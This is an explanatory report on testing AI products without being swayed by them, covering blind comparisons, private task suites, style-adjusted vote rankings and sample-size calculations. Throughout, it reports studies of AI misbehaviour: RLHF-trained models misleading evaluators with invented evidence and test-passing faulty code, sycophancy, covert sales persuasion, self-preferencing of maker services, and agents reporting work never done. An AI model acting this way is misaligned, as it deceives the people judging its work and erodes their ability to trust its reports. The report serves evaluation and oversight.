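# How organizations can test AI products without being swayed by them: blind comparisons, private tests, measured outcomes, outside evaluators and cross-checks

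## How can an AI product sway the company that is evaluating it?

Companies, hospitals and public agencies buy AI products to answer customers, draft documents, write software and decide routine cases. Most of these products run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. An organization choosing between two products often judges how well each one does the work by talking to it, reading its output and asking staff how they liked it. All three judgments rest on language the product generates, so a convincing product can be rated higher than its work deserves.

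In this report, the buyer is the organization that chooses, pays for and renews the product. The vendor is the company that sells it, and a reviewer is a person who rates it for the buyer. The persuasion effect is the part of a rating that comes from how convincing the product is rather than how well it does the buyer's task.

### From demonstration to renewal

A purchase typically starts with a demonstration that uses examples the vendor picked. Some of the buyer's staff then use the product on their own work in a trial, or "proof of concept." The buyer collects their feedback, signs, and decides a year or more later whether to renew. According to *Proof Is The Product*, an article from the market research firm Forrester, the group making such a decision now averages 13 people from business units, IT, finance, security and the eventual users. Forrester argues that trials are useful because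 an AI product's value depends on the buyer's own data and workflows, which a demonstration cannot reproduce. A trial also gives the group a shared experience to base its arguments on.

That is a good reason to run trials. But if the product is persuasive, it can sway the whole group, and Forrester also recommends trials to vendors as a way to move deals along. By renewal time, the buyer has a past decision to defend. *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* (Sweeney, 2026), an opinion piece by a consultant, describes teams adding workarounds and sponsors defending their choice while the cost of switching climbs. Sweeney recommends agreeing on a baseline and written measures of success before launch. This is one practitioner's experience, but it fits the timeline, since the later a buyer judges the product, the more that judgment rests on months of contact with it.

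### Where the product shapes the judgment

Researchers have best measured how AI products sway people through conversation, mostly by studying sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. An experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is closer to a product trial. In it, 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the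 others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Users can also rate an AI product lower when it puts accuracy ahead of agreeing with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with different standing instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave a baseline no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

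In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not detectably differ. The ratings and the emails came from different people doing different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly rewarded worse work. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so part of the penalty may be for tone. A buyer should worry more about the ordinary model. Adding flattery did not raise its ratings, probably because it was already quite sycophantic.

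An AI product can also sway reviewers through its account of its own work, because reviewers who doubt an answer often ask the product to justify it. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4's replies first added supporting statistics. When they pushed further, the replies offered apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Later replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

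The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may have no single correct answer, so defending a position may not be a fault. Both points are fair. The logs show how the model replied when challenged, but establishing a persuasion effect in the sense used here would require a comparison with consultants who got plain answers to the same questions. The study still gives a reason not to let the product settle disputes about its own output.

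AI-written text also reaches the buyer from outside. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance, and language models did no better. People were suspicious of glowing reviews and easier to fool with fake negative ones, which a rival vendor might exploit. The study used consumer reviews, so it may apply less to companies, which can also call references and read contracts. But Forrester describes generative AI as a primary source of information for business buyers, so machine-written opinion may reach the buying group before the first demonstration. Inside the company, a reviewer who uses the product to summarize the trial or draft the recommendation is letting it help write its own evaluation. How much that shifts a decision is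 unknown.

Finally, a product that advises a company on what else to buy may favor its own maker's services. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, had 13 models write code for 20 kinds of task, such as storing files or sending messages between programs, for which several cloud companies offer comparable services. They calculated how often each model chose services tied to its maker, then subtracted how often three models without such ties chose the same services. Six of the ten tied models showed a statistically significant preference for their maker's services, the largest being 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents, building a ten-file project over several steps, the largest preference was 39.2 points.

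Early choices also persisted. In the strongest case, once the first file used the maker's service, that maker's services made up 90.3% of the choices in later files that didn't need them. Catal and colleagues warn against reading intent into this, and popularity or better documentation could explain some of what remains after the comparison. Either way, the buyer grows more dependent on the maker, which makes it harder to leave at renewal even if it never affects a reviewer's rating.

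### Persuasion by the product and persuasion by the salesperson

An AI product can persuade reviewers through the output they are testing. Because they read that output as evidence, they may be less wary of persuasion in it than in a salesperson's pitch.

An AI product may also be more persuasive than a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with AI systems or human persuaders. The AI moved opinions on British policy questions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters were paid to prepare and could earn cash bonuses. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. The debaters took a minute and a half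 to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

The experiments covered text chats between strangers about politics and charity, so they don't show how an AI would fare against a sales manager who has known the head of procurement for ten years. The mechanism carries over more easily than the numbers do, because reviewers get fast, long, detailed replies in any trial of a chat-based product.

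The AI in those experiments was instructed to persuade, but training can have a similar effect when nobody asks for it. Many vendors use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after such training on two tasks: answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and were paid more for correct verdicts. The models' actual correctness barely changed with training, but evaluators judged their output correct more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the question task and by 14.3 points in programming.

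The training made the models' wrong answers more convincing. In one version of the question task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The text itself misled the evaluators, who did not know which version of the model they were rating, so hiding the name would not have helped them. These models were small and far weaker than today's products. More capable models may make fewer errors, but those errors may also be harder to spot.

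A vendor can be swayed by its own product in the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Before launch, the standard test results looked good and a small group of live users liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later called that the wrong decision. Its trial was much like one a corporate buyer would run, with far more users and expertise, and its results were still misleading.

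### When the model has orders to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of deliberate persuasion in a buying decision. It reports two preregistered experiments, with predictions filed in advance, on 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant browsed a catalog of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. A random fifth of the titles were "sponsored", which most participants did not know. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top. Others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

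The assistant's instructions varied. One version listed sponsored titles first but described every book neutrally. Another was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored titles. A third had the same instructions, but participants were warned and saw "Sponsored" labels. A fourth was instructed to persuade participants without letting them notice. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the assistant had favored any books, and which ones. The last column of the table gives the share of the titles a participant named that were sponsored, counted as zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

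| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored title | Accuracy in naming promoted titles |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored titles first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with orders to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

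Random choice would have produced about 20%, so the chat format alone had very little effect. Nearly all of the increase came from the instruction to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly from one another. Labels and a warning lowered the figure by 5.7 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The labeled version ran about two weeks after the unlabeled one, with newly recruited people, so that comparison is a little less reliable than the others. The assistant was less persuasive with concealment but still did far better than the search page, and only 14.6% of those participants reported any bias.

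The assistants almost always praised the sponsored books, but the best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. This is a correlation, because the assistants chose these tactics themselves in each conversation. It suggests checking whether a product that compares itself with a rival gives itself a fair-sounding paragraph and the rival a grudging sentence.

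People who used an assistant reported higher satisfaction than people who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. That makes satisfaction an awkward measure for anyone running a trial. Offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the persuasion created real conviction, since a reluctant buyer would have taken the cash. After the researchers revealed the purpose of the study, about 5 points fewer kept the book in each of the three persuasion groups, so most people stood by a choice that the assistant had steered.

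### What changes when the buyer is a company

An e-book costs a few dollars, and one person chooses it in about ten minutes. Salvi and colleagues list the single cheap product and the single session among their study's limits, and add that repeated use could build either trust or skepticism. Their assistants were also selling somebody else's goods, whereas a product on trial is effectively selling itself.

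A buying group of 13 is probably harder to sway than one person when its members disagree for unrelated reasons. But several of the 13 will never have used the product and will rely on colleagues who have. If the product pleased those colleagues for the same reason, the group has one repeated impression instead of several independent ones.

Larger stakes should make people more careful, but people with a reason to be careful can still be swayed. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators for correct verdicts, and the programmers among them could run the code, yet they accepted more wrong work after the model's training. They were also short of time, as staff testing a product on top of their normal jobs usually are. A company does have an advantage over the e-book reader, because it uses the product repeatedly and can learn of errors later. For example, a wrongly rejected insurance claim can lead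 to a complaint, though somebody has to connect the complaint to the product.

There is still little evidence on professionals. The consultants in Walsh's account were professionals working on a realistic case, but the study recorded the model's tactics and did not compare two products. There appears to be no experiment in which procurement staff choose between AI products whose true quality the researchers already know. Until there is one, it is safest to assume that the effect on companies has the same direction but may differ in size.

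### A simple model of a rating

It helps to write a reviewer's rating as a sum:

rating = quality + persuasion effect + random error

A reviewer's rating of an AI product reflects the product's quality, meaning how well it does the buyer's task, along with a persuasion effect and random error. Random error comes from mood, luck with the examples and differences between reviewers, and it averages out to zero over many ratings. The persuasion effect does not average out, because it pushes every reviewer's rating of a given product in the same direction.

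An imaginary insurer is choosing between two products that settle claims. Product A settles 70% of claims correctly and product B settles 74%, but persuasion adds 8 points to A's rating and 1 point to B's. Without random error, A scores 78 and B scores 75, so the insurer buys the worse product. Product A settles 30 of every 100 claims wrongly, and reviewers accept 8 of those as correct, or about a quarter. Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted 65.1% of wrong answers in the case described above, so this example is not extreme.

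Suppose the insurer adds reviewers. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and *n* people rate each product independently, the random error in the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/*n*). With 4 reviewers per product, that is 7.1 points, and A scores higher about 66% of the time. With 25 reviewers, it is 2.8 points, and A scores higher about 86% of the time. With 100, it is 1.4 points, and A scores higher about 98% of the time. Adding reviewers reduces the random error but not the 7-point difference in persuasion, so a bigger survey makes the insurer more certain of the wrong answer.

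A wins because its 7-point advantage in persuasion exceeds its 4-point shortfall in quality. If persuasion had raised both products' scores by 8 points, the insurer would have ranked them correctly. But at renewal the insurer compares A with its own claims staff, not with B, so all 8 points count in A's favor.

Adding the terms together is a simplification. Persuasion works partly by hiding errors, so it can raise the score more for a product that makes more of them, and it sways a skeptical reviewer less than a trusting one. The sum still shows that a defense has to reduce the persuasion or limit how much it affects the score. Buyers have five main defenses.

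| Defense | What it is | Influence it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | Reviewers score outputs without knowing which product made them | Brand, sales contact and attachment to a familiar product |
| Private task suite | The buyer tests on tasks from its own work that vendors have never seen | Examples the vendor picked, and tuning to known tests |
| Measured outcomes | The buyer records what happens after the work goes into use, such as errors found, and compares it with similar staff or cases without the product | The product's account of its own work, and users' liking for it |
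| Outside evaluator | Someone with no stake in the sale tests the product | The buyer's commitment to its own choice, and impressions from the trial |
| Cross-check | A model from another vendor scores the output | The advantage a product gains from explaining or grading its own work |

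## What does a blind comparison hide, and what still shows?

Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Stop chasing AI benchmarks*, a *Fortune* commentary for business leaders, that companies have experts or end users do a blind review of a sample of outputs. A blind comparison of several products hides the brands, but reviewers can still be swayed by persuasive language in the outputs.

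### Running the comparison

A buyer can run one in six steps:

1. Give every product the same tasks, with the same files, instructions and number of attempts.
2. Take out the names and the interface. Someone who will not be scoring exports each output to an ordinary file and deletes product names from the text, the file name and the document properties.
3. Even out the formatting, preferably by asking every product for the same template and length. Reformatting afterwards risks changing the content.
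4. Randomize the order, meaning both which output appears on the left and the sequence in which each reviewer sees the tasks.
5. Write down the scoring rule before anyone sees an output: what counts as a win, what happens to ties, how many comparisons to run and what margin would justify a purchase. A buyer who stops counting once the favorite is ahead will too often find a difference that doesn't exist.
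6. Reveal the names only after the reviewers have handed in every score.

Whether to even out the formatting is debatable. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test built from professional work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals write tasks from their own jobs. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabeled deliverables, some from AI models and some from people. The researchers removed model names from file names but left style and content alone, which makes sense for a slide deck, where the layout is part of the work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reused GDPval to estimate the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, did even out the formatting. Its software extracted each file's contents, masked the file's origin and balanced the order in which files appeared, though a model did the judging.

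Blind comparisons also benefit from checks on the reviewers. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model, then asked people to compare the models blind. The researchers discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, excluded the organizers' votes, and added attention checks in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of the 102 attention checks, but only 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes survived the screening.

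### How many comparisons a buyer needs

If two products are equally good, each should win about half the time. Suppose one wins 55%. Whether that is an advantage or luck depends on the number of comparisons, and two conventions set that number. A 5% two-sided test accepts a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the products are equal. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size the buyer cares about. If *d* is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, the buyer needs roughly

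*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*² ≈ 1.96 / *d*²

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for those two conventions, and 0.25 is the variance of one evenly matched comparison. Telling a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 780 comparisons, while a 60% win rate takes about 195 and a 70% win rate about 50.

Ties further increase the number of comparisons needed. In the insurer's case, product A is right on 70% of claims and product B on 74%. If the products make their mistakes independently, exactly one of them is right on about 40% of claims, and B wins 55% of those. The rest are ties, so the insurer needs nearly 2,000 claims to get enough decisive comparisons, even if reviewers make no mistakes. It needs fewer if both products tend to fail on the same hard claims.

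Real reviewers often disagree about which output is better. In GDPval, two experts grading the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. If each expert errs independently and equally often, that agreement rate means each picks the better output about 82% of the time. A true 60% win rate would then look like 56%, and the buyer would need about 470 comparisons to detect it instead of 195. GDPval's experts took over an hour per comparison, so 470 would take one expert about twelve weeks of full-time work. This rough calculation ignores ties and assumes every pair is equally hard to judge.

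Adding tasks provides more evidence than having more people score the same output, because gradings of the same task are not independent. GDPval's 1,980 gradings per model, for example, come from 220 tasks, each tried three times, with three people grading each attempt.

Few buyers will run 780 careful comparisons. A buyer who runs 50 can still detect a large difference but should treat a narrow win as a tie.

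### What a name does to a reviewer

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured the effect of a label while holding the text constant. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one small incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite the plain version in 30 of those styles. Their 2025 experiment showed 556 people five pairs of passages each and asked them to choose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. It randomly assigned participants to see no labels, correct labels or reversed labels.

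| What participants saw | Chose the AI passage |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% |

Results with correct and reversed labels differed by 13.7 points. Compared with no labels, a correct label lowered the AI passage's result by 7.5 points, more than the 5-point advantage that 780 comparisons can detect. The labels influenced AI models acting as judges even more.

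An "AI" or "human" label differs from a vendor's name, and judging literary style depends more on taste than judging claims handling does. Staff might also favor a famous brand or mark it down. So the numbers don't apply to vendor comparisons, but there is little reason to think that reviewers who know the vendor's name ignore it.

Doctors have treated blinding as a standard safeguard since about 1950. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The paper compares odds ratios, the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. By this measure, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 36% on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

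Reclassifying a median of just 3% of patients per trial would have removed this difference. The errors favored the treatment, because unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients but only 18% fewer in the comparison group. Similarly, a buyer's project sponsor might overlook the chosen product's mistakes a little more often than its rival's.

The later and larger MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), analyzed 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses and found no such average effect. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the ratio between unblinded and blinded results was 1.01, where 1 means no difference and a lower number means the unblinded results were exaggerated. The interval ran from 0.86 to 1.18, which is consistent with a modest average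 exaggeration but not one of 36%.

Hróbjartsson is an author of both papers. The 2012 review compared two judgments of mostly the same patients, while MetaBLIND compared different trials, which can differ in many other ways. Trials with two sets of assessors are unusual, though, and 15 of the 21 in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, rates the comparisons within trials as moderate-certainty evidence that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits, and the comparisons between trials as low-certainty evidence.

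Comparisons within trials are closer to a buyer's situation, because a buyer wants to know whether the same output would score differently without the product's name. Knowing the name probably affects subjective judgments, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that researchers keep blinding anyway, and for a buyer it takes little more than some file preparation.

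### What the text still carries

Blinding removes only the influence of knowing which product a response came from. Blinded reviewers still respond to its length, layout, fluency, confidence and flattery, because these are in the text.

The largest public record of blind votes on AI models probably belongs to Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes before seeing the names. Arena counts more than 82 million votes. It converts them into ratings with a formula that estimates how likely one model is to beat another. The style-adjusted version is

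P(A beats B) = σ(*q*A − *q*B + γ · style difference)

Here *q*A and *q*B are the strengths of the two models, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths and equal styles give σ(0), or 50%. The style difference is the gap between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Each of these features has a coefficient γ, which measures how much it moves votes. A regression estimates the strengths and coefficients together from all the votes, so wins that a model's style can explain no longer raise its *q*.

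*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced the adjustment for style. It divides the difference between two answers on each style feature by their total, (A − B)/(A + B), because 20 extra words matter more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. Length had the most influence of these features. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models of the time. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

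In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of the longer answers came from better models, which the formula accounts for. In the second round of voting, the coefficient for length was 0.39 per standard deviation. Between equally strong models with otherwise identical formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win σ(0.39), or about 60% of the time.

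Tone also matters in blind comparisons. Arena had a model sort answers by tone and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena added tone and emoji to the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. A company's blind reviewers may be less swayed by enthusiasm than visitors to a free website, but the setup is otherwise much the same.

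### Is style a bias or part of quality?

The adjustment subtracts the effect of style, which may be a mistake, because a longer answer may be more complete and a clearly laid-out one may be easier to use.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this on Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. They analyzed 137,293 decisive blind votes on 116 models, adding features such as vocabulary variety and sentence length to the usual adjustment. With all of these factors included, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, which moves an even match from 50% to about 52.6%. More varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds.

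These effects look small, but 36 of the 116 models moved ten or more places in the ranking. In July 2026, turning on the site's own style adjustment on its live leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Adjusting the ranking did not improve its agreement with tests that have right answers, as a more accurate ranking should. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capability tests, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven outside benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues checked, though none of the differences was statistically clear. They conclude that the votes alone can't separate the two explanations, and recommend publishing both rankings.

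A buyer can do the same and see whether the winner changes, but estimating the coefficients takes many votes. With 795 votes in their first round, Huang and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of length from zero, so a company with 200 comparisons can't expect to adjust for it. It's better to specify the same length and template in every product's instructions.

### Models that learn what wins votes

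Style becomes a bigger problem when a vendor trains its model on human approval. The best evidence is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which evaluators judged blind. In one version of the question-answering task, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model was trained this way and 58.5% afterward. There were only two possible verdicts, so after the training the evaluators did worse than random guessing.

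In a pilot for the programming task, Wen and colleagues saw that evaluators checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers then trained the model on a similar signal, rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. The model learned to write programs that passed the kind of check a busy person does, and evaluators accepted faulty programs 18.3 percentage points more often.

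In Huang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, each AI agent had three days to improve its model after a first round of voting, using the 213 to 276 blind comparisons that involved that model. In a second round of voting, eight of the ten models narrowed their gap to a reference model that NVIDIA had tuned from the same base, even after adjustment for style.

Scores on 12 capability benchmarks rose by a median of 2 points, on a scale where 0 is the untuned base model and 100 is NVIDIA's version. Changes in human ratings were unrelated to changes in benchmark scores.

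The median answer from the model whose rating rose most grew from 61 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 508. The added length was probably partly a real improvement, since a fifth of the model's original answers were under 150 characters. Length doesn't explain all the rating gains, because another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

A third case is more troubling for a buyer, because the blind votes did not reveal two harmful changes in a model. The model gained 68 rating points while its score for giving useful help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5 (lower is safer). Its benchmark progress also fell by 18 points, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring software reads.

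This experiment measured preference, not whether people accepted wrong answers, so it only partly supports Wen and colleagues. Nobody seems to have repeated their design on today's strongest models. Vendors do tune for votes, though. In April 2025 Arena said the experimental Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference," according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

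### Professional work under expert eyes

GDPval's graders are about as good as a buyer could hope for. The professionals who took part averaged 14 years' experience, and the graders wrote detailed justifications and had no ten-minute limit. The tasks would take an expert seven hours on average. In results that Patwardhan and colleagues published in October 2025, graders judged 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the human professional's.

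Scores have risen quickly since. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, discusses a result of 70.9% that GPT-5.2 reached only two months later. The testing company Artificial Analysis has run its own version in 2026. Its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranks models by blind comparisons of their deliverables, and in June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 was first with a rating of 1,890. These ratings compare models with one another, so they are not win rates against professionals.

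The 2025 results also show that expert preference can reward appearance over accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 came first largely on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. That ranking might suit a marketing agency, but an accounting firm would probably want the reverse, and asking experts only which deliverable is better doesn't let the firm give accuracy more weight.

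### Where blinding breaks down

Experts can sometimes guess the source of an output. Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Staff who have used one product for a year will recognize it more easily than a stranger. The buyer can measure this by asking reviewers, after they finish scoring, to guess which product made each output. If they do clearly better than chance, the scores again include some of the label's effect.

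Interactive work is harder to blind because a reviewer who converses with a product sees its interface, habits and speed. Scale AI's voting site adjusts for speed, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists loading time, length and formatting among the factors to control. GDPval avoids the problem by giving each model the full instructions at once, with no back-and-forth, but this leaves out much of what an employee does with an assistant.

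Longer conversations may weaken the effect of some surface features. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. More varied vocabulary kept nearly all of its advantage. Users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

When a product works for hours as an agent, a blind reviewer sees the finished file but not the steps that led to it. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. During those turns an agent might open files it shouldn't, or report work it never did. Votes on finished work can miss this, and in October 2026 Arena's *Product Changelog* announced a separate index of unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion"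 by agents.

One partial fix is to have some staff operate the products while others, who have never seen the interfaces, score only the output. The buyer should assign operators to products at random, because a skilled operator can make a weak product look good. The scorers can't judge how pleasant or frustrating a product is to use, so the buyer has to assess that separately.

### Check the work instead of choosing a favorite

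Most of these failures come from asking reviewers which output they prefer, so the main fix is to ask them questions whose answers they can look up. For the insurer, that means asking whether the product applied the right clause of the policy, whether the amount is correct and whether the letter quotes the customer's file accurately. Reviewers should write down the answers, or take them from claims that staff have already settled, before they read what the product wrote. A convincing explanation is then less likely to sway them.

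Reviewers also need time. The answer keys that exposed the errors in Wen and colleagues' study came from readers with no time limit and from much longer lists of program tests. Reviewers who have three minutes per item can end up judging how correct the output sounds, even when asked whether it is correct.

Preference is still useful for some judgments, such as whether a letter is kind. The buyer can score it separately from correctness, so that an attractive layout cannot make up for a wrong total.

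Checking every output thoroughly is expensive, but the buyer can concentrate on the outputs that reviewers accepted. In the insurer's case, reviewers accepted 78 claims from product A, of which 8 were wrong, and 75 from product B, of which 1 was wrong. If an experienced adjuster rechecks 100 randomly chosen accepted claims from each product, still without seeing the product names, the adjuster should find about 10 errors among A's and 1 among B's. Correcting the scores for those errors lowers A's to about 70 and B's to about 74, which puts the better product first.

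## What makes a private set of test tasks trustworthy?

Reviewers who look up the answers are harder to sway than reviewers who pick a favorite, but they still have to read every output. A private task suite removes most of that reading, because the buyer decides the right answers in advance and counts how many each product gets right. The count can still be misleading if the suite is too small, the buyer has reused it too many times, or the vendor has seen it.

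### Building the suite

Small companies already do a rough version of this. On Google's developer forum, a post titled *Benchmark* describes how one team looked for a model to replace Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google was about to retire. The team tested three models on the 12 prompts it uses in production, for jobs such as close reading and translation, with the same difficult paragraph from *Moby-Dick* as input each time. It then read all 36 outputs and used a judge model for a second opinion.

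Real prompts and a deliberately hard text were good choices. But the team ran each prompt once per model, on a single paragraph, so luck had a large say. If it had scored the 12 prompts as pass or fail, the margin of error would have been about 28 points either way. A sturdier suite takes five steps:

1. Draw recent tasks at random from the buyer's own records. A sponsor who picks them by hand will tend to pick what the product already does well, and last month's tasks are unlikely to be in a model's training data.
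2. Add hard and rare cases on purpose, and report their results separately.
3. Write down the correct answer to each task, or a check that anyone can run, before any product attempts it.
4. Split the tasks in two. The trial team uses the tuning set to improve each product's instructions. Someone outside the team keeps the decision set until the final choice.
5. Run each task several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

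When a test includes extra hard cases, its total score no longer estimates how accurate the product would be on real work. Suppose 5% of the insurer's claims are complex. A random sample of 200 would include about ten of them, too few to judge by, so the insurer tests 140 routine claims and 60 complex ones instead. A product that settles 76% of the routine claims and 40% of the complex ones correctly scores 65% on that test. On the insurer's real mix of claims, it would score 74% (0.95 × 76 + 0.05 × 40).

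### Why checking results leaves less room for persuasion

A script that compares each settlement with the correct amount isn't affected by the explanation, so in the insurer's case it would score the products at their true rates, 70% for A and 74% for B.

The answer key doesn't have to be perfect. If 5% of the reference amounts are wrong, and correct settlements of those claims are marked wrong, A scores 66.5% and B scores 70.3%. Both lose a few points, but the ranking stays the same because mistakes in the key don't favor the more persuasive product.

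Private test tasks can favor product A if staff drafted the reference answers with its help, because those answers will share some of its mistakes. A's reasoning can also persuade someone reviewing its failed tasks that its answers were acceptable. The insurer can hide the product's name and reasoning from whoever decides these appeals, and apply any correction to every product's score.

A check can also be too shallow to show whether a product does the task well. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment got better at passing simple tests without getting better at the task, so the insurer should check more than the settlement total. Qualities with no checkable answer still need blind reviewers, because using a judge model instead would let impressions affect the scores again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that models trained on a judge model's feedback may learn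 to produce the long answers that the judge scores highly instead of improving.

### How far to trust the score

If a product succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 6.9 points, so a score of 50% fits a true rate from 43% to 57%. Many purchases depend on smaller differences. On 200 claims, the insurer's product B, which is truly 4 points better, would outscore A only about four times in five. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 680 claims, and detecting the difference by the conventional standard used for blind comparisons would take nearly 2,000.

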